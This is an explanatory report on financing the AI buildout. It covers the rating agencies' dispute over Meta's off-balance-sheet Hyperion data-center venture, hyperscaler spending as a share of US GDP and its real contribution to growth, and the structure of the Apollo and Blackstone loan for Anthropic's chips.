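Meta put its maximum exposure to the venture at $45.95 billion as of the end of 2025. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column, contrasted that figure with Meta's decision to keep the debt off its balance sheet. Most of that exposure is the $12.3 billion in rent and the full $28 billion threshold. Meta would owe the full threshold only if it left at once and the campus were worth nothing, so $45.95 billion far overstates the likely cost. Meta records the guarantee at zero because it doesn't consider a payment probable, so the zero isn't an estimate of the likely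 cost either.

### Were the leases hidden?

Lichtenberg called the $662 billion a "hidden obligation". Gonzales, who co-wrote the study, disagreed in a statement to Lichtenberg. He said the companies had not used structuring to avoid a liability, and that they had not yet received the services that would trigger it, "but they will".

Moody's got the $662 billion from the companies' own filings. Anyone can find it there, but it takes some work because each company presents its leases differently. According to Sean, Microsoft reports the leases that have not commenced below its table of lease payments, Meta puts them in a note on commitments, and Amazon lists them in a table of commitments by year. Moody's advises investors to read both the lease footnote and the footnote on future contractual commitments.

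A careful reader could also have foreseen the increase from Alphabet's reports, which listed $23.9 billion of leases not yet commenced in the second quarter of 2025 and $42.6 billion in the third. The larger figure included an option to buy a property, because Alphabet considered itself reasonably certain to use it. The "reasonably certain" test can therefore also add future payments to the count.

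The $662 billion is therefore not hidden. That word more accurately describes the renewal rent and the guarantees, though Meta disclosed a good deal about those too. Its filings give the length of the renewal options, the starting threshold and the conclusion that a payment isn't probable, so an outsider can work through cases like the ones above. But investors can't see how likely Meta thinks it is to renew, how quickly the threshold declines, or what Meta expects the campus to be worth in 2033. They have more reason to worry about the payments for which they have no figure than about the $662 billion in the ZeroHedge headline.

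### The disagreement between Moody's and S&P

S&P had reached a more favorable view of Hyperion four months earlier. Beignet hired S&P to analyze the deal, and S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) describes how S&P treated the deal in its separate assessment of Meta.

S&P considered whether to consolidate Beignet, which would mean treating its $27.3 billion of debt as Meta's own. It wrote that the site's importance to Meta's business would normally be a reason to consolidate, but decided against it because the short leases give Meta enough freedom to leave.

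The other question was whether to count the guarantee as debt. S&P gave it a value of zero. An independent appraisal had valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount, so S&P expected Meta could leave without paying anything. S&P said it would keep watching and might change its treatment, whatever the accounting rules required.

Gonzales of Moody's told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". When asked why Moody's had waited more than four months after the deal to object, he cited disclosures Meta had published that month.

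Moody's said it might make a non-standard adjustment. Its standard method starts from the lease liability that the company reports. A non-standard adjustment would add Moody's own estimate of the cash the company is likely to pay in renewal rent, under the guarantee, or both. If Meta is assumed not to renew, this could add up to $10 billion to its debt for the guarantee. Moody's planned to decide case by case as the start of each lease approached.

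The two agencies' positions were closer than IFR's headline suggests. In February, Moody's had said only that it might make an adjustment, and S&P had said it might make one later. They differed mainly in how much they trusted the campus's present value as a guide to its future value.

S&P counts the guarantee when it rates Beignet's debt but not when it assesses Meta. The two treatments can be consistent, because a guarantee can be valuable to lenders even if the guarantor will probably never have to pay. According to The Information, S&P's analysts considered the project itself quite risky and counted the guarantee among the things that reduced the risk to lenders.

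The weakness in S&P's argument is that Meta is most likely to leave when the campus is worth least. S&P relied on an appraisal from 2025 or earlier, when computing power was scarce. Meta would probably give up two gigawatts of capacity only if it had too much, and other companies might then have too much as well. The appraisal is a poor guide to what the campus would sell for then. Moody's therefore has the better argument about the long-term risk, although S&P's zero is defensible as a starting point, since Moody's also accepts a value near zero before the tenant takes over.

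Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, offers some support for Moody's view. It places Hyperion among the deals in which the debt's rating follows the tenant's own credit. In such deals, it says, a hyperscaler signs a lease that lasts until the debt matures and backs it with a guarantee. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, so Hyperion fits that description only if investors count on Meta to renew or, if it doesn't, to pay under the guarantee. Investors who treat the debt almost as Meta's own are making that assumption.

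By August, S&P Global Ratings also found that structures including SPVs and residual value guarantees were making credit analysis of these deals more complex (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026).

### Who had reason to worry

The study didn't immediately threaten the ratings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, which had little debt for their size. Oracle was at more risk because its rating was only two notches above junk, and its investors were already unhappy about its debts, according to IFR. An adjustment that barely affected Microsoft's rating could reduce Oracle's to junk. IFR also quotes an unnamed technology analyst at a large bank, who thought the companies were using these deals simply to keep construction costs off their balance sheets. If the deals stopped doing that, the companies would have to borrow more themselves.

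Meta doesn't consolidate Beignet, the Hyperion venture, because it judges that it lacks the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's economic performance. Meta considers these to be finding new tenants and selling the property. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this and approved the accounts without qualification. But it listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label for judgments that auditors find particularly difficult, and called the assessment "especially challenging".

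IFR's *Hyperion irony* concluded that other companies couldn't rely on Hyperion as a template, because a different auditor might not accept such a close call. The column also questioned whether Meta needed the arrangement at all. Meta had little debt, and Beignet paid more interest than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. The bonds rose by about ten points soon after the sale, which suggests that the first buyers bought them cheaply.

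Meta nevertheless went on to announce a similar venture with BlackRock for a data center in El Paso, Texas, with $12.5 billion of debt. Meta will again own 20%, lease the whole campus for four years with four options to extend, and provide residual value guarantees.

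## February to November 2026: Data-center spending measured against US GDP

Besides Moody's lease count, the May story repeated Apollo's forecast of $646 billion in 2026 capital expenditure (capex) by the same five hyperscalers. The forecast comes from Apollo's February chart book, *Putting the total amount of hyperscaler capex into perspective* (Slok, Shah and Galwankar, 2026).

Slok and colleagues put the $646 billion at about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. US GDP is roughly $32 trillion.

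Most of the other charts compare the figure with something familiar:

| Compared with | Amount | $646 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| GDP of Argentina | $683 billion | 95% |
| GDP of Sweden | $662 billion | 98% |
| GDP of Singapore | $574 billion | 113% |
| US defense spending | $917 billion | 70% |
| US corporate income tax receipts | $486 billion | 133% |
| Growth in US bank lending, 2025 | $711 billion | 91% |
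| Growth in US consumer spending, 2025 | $1,078 billion | 60% |

The chart book's summary describes the capex as roughly equal to the GDP "for Singapore, Sweden and Argentina", which sounds like the three countries combined. The chart shows each country separately. Together their GDP is about $1.9 trillion, three times the capex. (Sweden's $662 billion matches Moody's lease count by coincidence.)

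Slok and colleagues give $917 billion as expected US defense spending for 2026, but Apollo's web version lists it as 2025 spending. In either case, five companies planned to spend about 70% of that amount.

The last two rows of the table are less useful because they compare a whole year's capex with the *growth* of something else. Goldman Sachs figures, which Batycka cites in *AI is no longer just an equity story*, imply that the five companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. Capex of $646 billion would therefore be an increase of about $236 billion, which is less than a quarter of the growth in consumer spending.

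The forecast was also out of date by the time ZeroHedge repeated it. In May, Goldman expected the five companies to spend $751 billion on capex in 2026. *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* (Ip, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expected more than $800 billion, about 2.5% of GDP, followed by $1.1 trillion in 2027.

### What Slok published in May

Slok published new figures in the two weeks before the story, but they concern bonds and corporate spending, not GDP. On May 18 he reported that AI accounted for 49% of net investment-grade bond issuance so far that year. AI's share was 38% for high-yield bonds and 87% for venture capital.

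A month later, *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, gave the dollar amounts. AI-related borrowers had raised $140 billion in investment-grade bonds, and other borrowers had raised $146 billion. In high-yield bonds, AI-related borrowers had raised $21 billion and others $34 billion. These amounts give the same percentages as in May, so the paper probably uses the same data.

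Net issuance is new bonds minus the bonds that companies repay, which makes AI's share look larger. Suppose companies outside AI sell $600 billion of bonds and repay $454 billion of old ones. Their net issuance is $146 billion. If AI companies sell $140 billion and repay nothing, they account for 49% of net issuance but only 19% of the bonds sold. The 49% is a good measure of who is adding debt, but it doesn't mean that half of a typical bond fund is now in AI.

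On May 22, Slok reported in Apollo's *IT Capex Now Accounts for More Than a Third of S&P 500 Capex Spending* that the information technology sector accounted for a record 35% of S&P 500 capex. He attributed this to the hyperscalers' race to build. But under the index's standard sectors, Amazon is a consumer company, and Alphabet and Meta are communications companies. Slok doesn't say whether he reclassified them. If he didn't, the 35% leaves out three of the five hyperscalers.

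Counting spending by company avoids the problem. De Chazal, an economist at the investment bank William Blair, found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $376 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, or 28% of the S&P 500 total.

### Comparisons with telecoms and housing

Slok returned to GDP on August 6. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (2026), he put hyperscaler capex at 0.3% of GDP in 2019 and 1.4% in 2025. Analysts on average expected about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. Slok set this against two earlier booms that ended in recessions:

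| Boom | Peak share of GDP | Total rise | Fastest rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms and fiber, late 1990s | 1.2% (2000) | 0.4 points | About 0.15 points |
| Housing, mid-1990s to 2005 | 6.6% (2005) | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Hyperscaler capex, 2023 to 2027 | 3.1% (2027, forecast) | 2.5 points | 0.85 points |

On this forecast, data-center spending as a share of GDP would still be less than half of housing's peak by 2027, but it would have risen further and faster than housing did. Housing fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, and Slok worried that data-center spending could also shrink about as quickly as it had grown.

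The 2027 figure is close to Morgan Stanley's forecast of $1.1 trillion, which would be 3.3% of GDP. Most of the rise in the last row hadn't happened yet. Capex rose 0.8 points, from 0.6% of GDP in 2023 to 1.4% in 2025, and the other 1.7 points were forecast for 2026 and 2027.

Slok was less consistent about telecoms. Later in August, on the CFR podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, he said telecoms spending rose from about 0.5% of GDP to 1.2%, a rise of 0.7 points, not 0.4. He also put the data-center buildout at about 1% of GDP "at the moment", heading for 3%. The 3% matches his forecast for hyperscaler capex, but that capex was already 1.4% of GDP in 2025, so starting from 1% overstates the coming rise.

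Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's broader projection, which includes power systems, puts the buildout at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* puts average spending at 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than railroads, highways or telecoms took during their booms.

### Why capex divided by GDP is not a contribution to GDP

US GDP counts only what is produced in the US. When Microsoft buys $1 billion of chips made in Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $1 billion. Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, so the purchase itself adds nothing. When Microsoft pays an American builder to put up the data center, most of the money counts. When it builds in Ireland, the spending appears in Microsoft's capex but not in US investment.

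GDP growth also depends on the change in spending, not its level. In this illustration, GDP is $10 trillion and hyperscalers double their capex from $100 billion to $200 billion, then hold it there. Four fifths of the spending is in the US, which is Slok's estimate for data-center construction. Three quarters of that US spending goes on imports, an assumption from Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

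| Illustration | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide capex | $100 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Spent in the US | $80 billion | $160 billion | $160 billion |
| Spent on imports | $60 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| US production | $20 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Capex divided by GDP | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Direct addition to growth | | 0.2 points | None |

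In the third year capex is still 2% of GDP, but it adds nothing to growth. Slok forecasts that capex will stay near 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029, so it would add almost nothing to growth in those years, even though the boom could be at its largest.

AI-related products rose from 15% of all US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, suggest why this growth may continue. Each generation of equipment is more powerful and much cheaper for what it does than the last, but companies benefit only if they keep buying the new one.

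Some hyperscaler capex also has little to do with AI. Amazon's includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and all five companies would buy servers for ordinary cloud computing even without an AI boom.

But capex can also understate the boom. If Meta leases a data center, the developer pays for the building, so the cost may not appear in Meta's capex. Hyperscaler capex doesn't include the chips that CoreWeave buys or those that Apollo's loan would buy for Anthropic. As leasing spreads, the five companies' capex will capture less of what the industry builds.

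Imports greatly affect Slok's comparison with housing. He writes that the change in a boom's share of GDP adds to or subtracts from GDP. This is fairly accurate for housing, because American builders do most of the work. If a tenth of the spending went on imports, the 2.2-point housing boom added about 2 points of US production. With the shares in the illustration, a 2.5-point rise in hyperscaler capex would add only 0.5 points of US production.

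A fall in data-center spending would also be gentler than the housing bust. If capex fell by 0.85 points of GDP a year, as fast as Slok expects it to rise, US production would directly lose only about 0.2 points a year. Housing lost more than a point a year after 2006. By this measure, the data-center boom is much smaller than the housing boom, though lost stock-market wealth or trouble among lenders could add to the damage.

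### How much AI has added to the economy

Estimates for 2026 range from almost nothing to most of the country's growth. They differ mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Period | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | First quarter of 2026 | 2% of GDP | Worldwide capex of five companies |
| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | 1.5% of GDP | All computing infrastructure in the US |
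| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% of GDP | The part due to AI |
| Furman | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% of GDP | US data-center investment above its old trend |
| Slok | Latest three quarters, as of November | 1.3 points of growth | AI investment before subtracting imports |
| Furman | Third quarter of 2026 | GDP 0.3% higher | Effect of the buildout after imports and higher interest rates |

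Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, notes that the five hyperscalers reported about $150 billion of capex in the first quarter, up from less than $80 billion a year earlier. That increase appears to account for 1 percentage point of the 6% growth in nominal GDP over the year. But Klein warns that the companies' figures are hard to reconcile with official statistics, and that it is unclear whether the investment adds to growth at all.

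Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, avoids the problem of foreign spending by starting from US statistics. Juniewicz, who works at the research group Epoch AI, adds up investment in computers, data-center construction and networking equipment. This came to about 1.5% of GDP, compared with an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. To find AI's share, Juniewicz extends the old trend in computer spending and attributes anything above it to AI. (A summary on another of the group's pages, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, gives the total as 1.4%.)

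Klein's 2% and Juniewicz's 0.8% are easy to reconcile. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of hyperscaler spending is in the US, which would reduce Klein's 2% to 1.4%. That is close to the 1.5% for all computing infrastructure, and subtracting the earlier average of 0.7% from 1.5% leaves about 0.8%. The match is partly coincidental, because Juniewicz also counts computers that other companies buy and leaves out Amazon's warehouses. The trend method will also understate AI spending if companies cut their ordinary computer spending to pay for AI.

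Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, uses a similar method but counts all communications equipment. He estimates that by the third quarter, total spending was about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, and that spending above trend was 1.3% of GDP. His figure is higher than Juniewicz's partly because it is from two quarters later.

None of these shares of GDP says how much the economy grew. For that, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve economists, estimate AI's contribution before and after trade. Axios reports their results for two quarters, as annual rates:

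| Contribution to growth | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related spending | 0.75 points | 1.18 points |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 points | −0.45 points |
| After imports | 0.14 points | 0.73 points |

The 1.18 is the sum of the other two figures. Between the quarters, the contribution before imports rose by about half but the contribution after imports rose fivefold, so a single quarter is a poor guide.

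Private forecasters disagreed just as widely that spring. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Weekly Market Recap* (2026) attributed nearly half of the first quarter's 2% growth, or almost a full percentage point, to AI-related capex. Pantheon Macroeconomics thought the direct boost was only about 0.2 points, because not all technology spending is related to AI and much of it goes on imports.

In *The Daily Spark* of November 19, 2026, Slok estimated that AI investment had contributed 1.3 percentage points of the economy's growth of about 2% over three quarters, or 65% of the total. This estimate is at the high end. He noted that it doesn't subtract imports and that the net boost is "likely somewhat smaller".

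Imports may reduce AI's contribution by more than "somewhat." In the Federal Reserve figures, they offset 81% of the gross contribution in one quarter and 38% in the next. If imports reduced Slok's 1.3 points by similar proportions, AI would have added 0.2 to 0.8 points, or roughly 10% to 40% of growth.

Even a correct share of growth doesn't show what would have happened without the boom. Furman tried to estimate this with a large economic model that the Federal Reserve uses. He started with the extra investment of 1.3% of GDP, which matches Slok's 1.3 points only by coincidence. About three quarters of it went on imports, leaving roughly 0.3% of GDP for US producers. The model also accounts for the higher interest rates that the extra demand brings, which discourage other investment, such as housing. He estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%.

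Including the boom in AI stocks, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, doubled the effect to about 0.6%. Furman notes that this is the result of one model. He also leaves out any gains from workers using AI, which he considers small so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues agree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity appears small.

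Furman's estimate better measures how much richer the boom has made the US, while Slok's shows where spending is growing. Slok calls AI the number one source of growth, but without the buildout the economy would have lost much less than 65% of its growth, because imports and interest rates would both have been lower.

### What a slower payoff could do

In the June paper for the European Central Bank forum, Slok considered what would happen if AI did better or worse than investors expected. If it did better, the risks would build slowly as some workers lost routine jobs and share prices rose to levels from which they could later fall. If it did worse, share prices could drop quickly, and some borrowers might struggle to refinance.

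Slok thought even the bad case would probably be more orderly than earlier technology busts. Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds now provide much of the money, and unlike banks, they don't depend on deposits that customers can withdraw overnight. He argued that a data center with a 20-year life suits a pension fund that needs income for 20 years. He also doubted that demand for AI computing would level off permanently.

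A fund that doesn't have to sell in a panic can wait for prices to recover, but waiting helps only if the asset keeps its value. Waiting therefore makes much less sense for chips, which may be obsolete in six years, than for a building.

Slok was more worried on July 9, in *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* (2026). Analysts expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, to more than double over the coming years. But the price of using AI models was falling, and Chinese models were gaining users. If the income came late, the companies would still have to pay for the equipment they had ordered. They would borrow more, and their credit ratings might fall. A drop in their share prices could also drag down the rest of the market, and the economy might enter a recession.

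By the end of July, analysts expected less free cash flow than they had a month before, as Slok had feared. According to Apollo (2026), they had raised their forecasts of operating cash flow, the cash a business earns before capex, but had raised their capex forecasts by more. In another note from Apollo (2026), on July 29, Slok asked whether demand for computing might level off well below the capacity under construction, leaving a glut of equipment that was quickly losing value. In June, he had thought a lasting ceiling unlikely.

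On August 9, Slok (2026) added in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that large companies outside the biggest technology firms were spending heavily on AI without earning higher profit margins. This gives a lender less reason to assume that these companies will keep increasing their AI spending. AI may still be saving them money, since competition can force companies to pass savings on to their customers.

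Furman's model predicts a milder outcome than the recession Slok describes. If the buildout ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after. Imports would fall along with investment, so foreign chip makers would absorb much of the loss. But the scenario includes only lower investment and lower share prices, so a wave of defaults on data-center debt would be an additional shock.

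On the podcast, Slok gave his own reason to doubt a repeat of 2008. The investment banks at the center of that crisis had more than $30 of assets for every dollar of their own money, he said, while the law bars some private credit funds from borrowing more than twice their own money. He attributed the severity of the 2008 recession mainly to the financial system, whereas in his August 6 note he had blamed the size of the fall in housing. The podcast's explanation is more convincing, and it makes the comparison of the two booms' growth rates less alarming.

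Lenders can lose heavily in a slump that barely affects GDP. A fund that lends $1 billion against imported chips can lose all of it, even if buying the chips added nothing to US output. For lenders, the important comparison is between capex and the cash available to fund it. *Monitoring the AI Trade* (Slok, Shah and Galwankar, 2026) put the five hyperscalers' capex at 80% of their operating cash flow in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Epoch AI expected capex to exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter.

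### Apollo's interest in the figures

Slok's employer was arranging the Anthropic loan while he published many of these notes. Nothing in them suggests that he worked on the loan or changed a figure to help sell it. Other sources also support his main numbers. Klein calculated the same 2% of GDP from company accounts, and Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 is slightly higher than his. Some of his notes would be unhelpful to someone selling the loan, especially those about a glut of equipment and a possible recession.

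But accurate figures can still help Apollo's business. The more money data centers need, the stronger the case for borrowing from firms like Apollo as well as from the bond market. Apollo's president, Jim Zelter, argued in May that the hyperscalers' plans would take "all markets", public and private.

Apollo's interest matters more when Slok judges how safe particular kinds of debt are. In the June paper, he wrote that many private data-center loans come with guarantees from hyperscalers or semiconductor companies. He considered the underlying risk the same as that of the guarantors' own bonds, with added protection from assets such as land and chips. He also suggested that regulators examine public markets at least as closely as private ones.

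This makes the kind of loan that Apollo was selling look safer than it is. A guaranteed loan is as safe as the guarantor's bonds only if the guarantee covers everything the lender is owed and the guarantor pays on time. The chips may also be worth least when the guarantor is weakest, because a slump in AI would hurt both.

Slok was more careful on the podcast in August. He said a data-center loan could be investment grade or junk, and that investors should ask what happens when a three- or five-year contract ends on an asset that lasts ten years. That question is a better test of the Anthropic loan than the June paper's general claim, and the answer depends on the loan's terms.

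## May and June 2026: The Apollo and Blackstone loan for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic needs computing power to train new Claude models and run them for customers, whose demand grew sharply in early 2026. Its run-rate revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic (2026) put it above $30 billion on April 6. By then more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February. In May the run rate passed $47 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

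Anthropic had to commit to new computing power before it had the revenue to pay for it. In November 2025, when its run rate was still below $9 billion, it promised to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The chips in the Apollo deal alone cost about $35 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in late May 2026, enough to buy the chips outright, but that would have taken more than half of the new money.

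Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Google designs the TPUs and their software. Broadcom turns Google's design into a chip that a factory can make, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, as Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* explains. The loan pays for whole racks, which are cabinets of chips with their networking and power equipment.

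### Which chips the loan pays for

AI companies often measure chip orders by the electric power the equipment needs, in gigawatts (GW). Four such figures appear in coverage of Anthropic's TPUs, and they are easy to mix up.

| Announced | Capacity | Due | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 1 GW | 2026 | TPUs under an agreement with Google Cloud |
| April 2026 | About 3.5 GW | From 2027 | Next-generation TPUs that Anthropic will get through Broadcom |
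| May 2026 | 5 GW | From 2027 | Anthropic's total for next-generation TPUs from Google and Broadcom, which probably includes the 3.5 GW |
| June 2026 | More than 20 GW | Through 2028 | Broadcom's goal for several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI |

The loan pays for a little over 1 GW. In the announcement of the deal, Broadcom (2026) described it as an expansion that Anthropic had already made public, with the first racks going into Fluidstack's sites in mid-2026. The loan therefore cannot be for the 3.5 GW that Anthropic will start to receive only in 2027. That much capacity would also cost too much, at more than $120 billion if each gigawatt costs $35 billion.

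The 1 GW from October 2025 is the closest match. But in a cloud agreement, the cloud company normally owns the machines and the customer pays to use them. In this deal, an SPV owns the racks, which are in data centers that Fluidstack rents. Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic has explained how the two arrangements fit together.

The distinction matters to lenders because the April agreement has an unusual condition. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) says that Anthropic's use of the 3.5 GW depends on its "continued commercial success". Broadcom attached this condition only to the later capacity, although *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, also applies it to the lease behind the Apollo loan. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic can cut its payments on the first gigawatt if business is poor, but it could still fail to make them.

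### From $36 billion to $34.5 billion

The deal grew out of a demand from Broadcom's customers. In its report for the quarter that ended on May 3, Broadcom warned shareholders that some of its largest customers no longer wanted to buy its AI chips or racks directly. They wanted Broadcom to buy complete racks and lease them out. Leasing the racks would have tied up tens of billions of dollars of Broadcom's money and left it with used racks if a customer stopped paying.

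Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, was still wary in March of using the company's finances to guarantee a customer's debt, according to an unnamed person quoted in 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Tan changed his mind partly because Nvidia was already helping its customers finance chips, and Broadcom risked losing sales. Broadcom asked Morgan Stanley to find a financing structure that would let it sell the chips without adding much debt to its own accounts.

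On April 6 Broadcom disclosed that it was talking to "certain operational and financial partners". The press had identified them by May 9, when Wallstreetcn ran a headline about Apollo and Blackstone discussing roughly $35 billion for Broadcom. (The headline appears among the related stories under 李's article, *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*.) Bloomberg reported on May 28 that the two firms were looking for other investors.

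At that stage the debt was about $36 billion. The Next Web reported that Broadcom would support about $31 billion of it, which left about $5 billion without support. In the final deal, those amounts fell to $30 billion and $4.5 billion, and none of the companies has said why.

The final debt is $34.5 billion, which the announcements rounded to $35 billion. Apollo also put in about $800 million of equity, for a total of about $35.3 billion, which also rounds to $35 billion.

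The closing date is less certain than most reports suggest. The best estimate is June 8, when, according to Broadcom's regulatory filing, it arranged for Apollo to take over the contracts and signed its own guarantee. Bloomberg had reported by June 6 that the firms had finalized the deal, and the companies announced it on June 9. Most likely, the investors agreed on prices in the first week of June and the parties signed the following Monday, June 8.

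### How the money moves

According to Broadcom's quarterly report, Apollo took over existing agreements to buy the racks, along with their leases, rather than negotiating a new lease with Anthropic. Broadcom calls the tenant only "a customer", but the size, the date and the five-year term leave little doubt that it is Anthropic.

The arrangement works in this order:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the racks for five years.
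2. Apollo's structured-finance business, Atlas SP Partners, sets up an SPV. Lenders promise the SPV $34.5 billion, and Atlas adds the $800 million of equity.
3. As racks become ready, the SPV draws part of the loan and buys them.
4. Anthropic pays rent to the SPV, which uses it to pay interest and repay the lenders.
5. After five years the lenders should have all their money back, and the SPV still owns the racks.

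Epoch AI calls the borrower, an SPV, "AI XPV Platform", but Broadcom uses that name for its whole program of more than 20 GW, in which this deal is the first of several. Broadcom also calls the entire $35 billion deal the program's initial "tranche", although the deal has three tranches of its own. A later loan under the program would probably have a different SPV and different lenders, so a default on one loan wouldn't automatically affect the other.

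Epoch AI expects the SPV to draw the money in about 16 stages, or an average of a little over $2 billion each. It says this will take a little more than a year, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. These estimates are hard to reconcile because $10.5 billion would still be undrawn at that point. Either the drawing continues well beyond a year, or the $24 billion refers only to the largest tranche, which is the same size. Apollo (2026) describes a "multi-year draw schedule", which favors the first explanation.

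Drawing the loan in stages saves the SPV interest. If it had borrowed everything in June 2026, it would have owed roughly $150 million a month in interest on the two largest fixed-rate parts of the debt alone, mostly for racks that hadn't arrived. Staging also protects the lenders. If Anthropic failed after three months, the lenders would have paid for only a few of the racks, and loan agreements usually let lenders stop funding after a default.

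But lenders earn less this way. Suppose an insurer commits $160 million, and the SPV draws $10 million of it at the start of each month for 16 months. The insurer has lent an average of $85 million over that period, so it earns the full interest rate on only about half of what it committed. It has to keep the rest safe and readily available, which probably earns it less. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, which summarizes the Financial Times, reports that some investors turned the deal down for this reason.

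Staging also doesn't remove the risk of late power connections. Other companies are building the data centers for these racks, including TeraWulf in Barker, New York. A person familiar with Anthropic's contracts told The Information that the chip leases start when the data centers are ready, according to 张. If a site opens six months late, Anthropic presumably starts paying rent on those racks six months late. The SPV can limit its losses by waiting to buy the racks. If it has already bought them, it owes interest on the debt while the chips sit idle and lose value, and it has very little equity to cover the shortfall.

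### The three tranches

*Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*, Communications Today's reprint of Bloomberg's report, gives the most detailed account of the debt. The table shows the interest if the SPV has drawn each tranche in full and repaid nothing.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Interest per year | Buyers | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Treasuries plus 1 percentage point | $300 million if Treasuries yield 4% | Banks | Yes |
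| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | $1.38 billion | Insurers and other institutions | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | $383 million | Investors willing to bet on Anthropic | No |

Treasuries are US government bonds, and lenders use their yield as a baseline because the risk of default is very low. The 4% is an assumption, so the A1 figure is an estimate. The A2 and B notes together cost $1.76 billion a year when fully drawn. The SPV may never pay quite that much in one year, because it will probably start repaying the early draws before it makes the last ones.

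Interest is a small part of what Anthropic has to cover because, according to 张, its rent also repays the senior notes in full within five years. On the simplifying assumption that the SPV draws all $34.5 billion on one day and repays all three tranches in five equal yearly payments, each payment would be about $8.2 billion with Treasuries at 4%. That is 91% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025, 27% of the figure it gave in April and 17% of the figure for May. Although the chips were the same, the lenders' view of the loan must have changed a good deal during the months of negotiation.

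A figure of $8 billion a year gives a reasonable idea of the scale of the rent, but the actual amount will differ because Atlas will want a return on its equity and payments will start at different times for different racks. Anthropic also has to pay Fluidstack separately for space in the data centers.

The interest rate is low compared with earlier chip loans. CoreWeave paid an average of about 11% in 2024. Broadcom's support probably accounts for most of the difference, because it lets investors treat the A1 and A2 notes much like Broadcom's own debt.

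The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2 investors also get paid before B investors and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone. That limit is right for an investor choosing between the two notes today, but the support may be worth more to the deal as a whole. Investors took $4.5 billion of direct exposure to Anthropic at 8.5%, but they might not have taken $34.5 billion at that rate, or at any rate. Without Broadcom, the loan would most likely have been much smaller.

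Reports differ slightly on the price of the B notes. Bloomberg's sources said they sold at par, or 100 cents per dollar of debt. The Financial Times' sources said investors paid 98 or 99 cents, depending on how much they bought. On $4.5 billion, that discount would save buyers $45 million to $90 million, which makes little difference to the deal. It would raise the true cost of the B notes somewhat above 8.5%.

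The senior notes have private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, which means the rating agency shares them with the borrower and its investors but doesn't publish them. Neither the agency nor the exact grade is public, and there is no report of any rating for the B notes. This makes the deal harder to assess than Hyperion, where S&P published an A+ rating and its reasons. An outsider can't tell how much the senior notes' rating depends on Broadcom's promise and how much on Anthropic's rent or the racks.

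Much of what the public knows about the tranches comes from people who spoke to reporters without giving their names.

| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| Five-year leases, Apollo's takeover of the contracts, Broadcom's maximum exposure of $29 billion | Broadcom's quarterly report |
| About $35 billion for more than 1 GW at Fluidstack's sites | The companies' joint announcement |
| Multi-year drawing of the loan, roles of the banks | Apollo's announcement |
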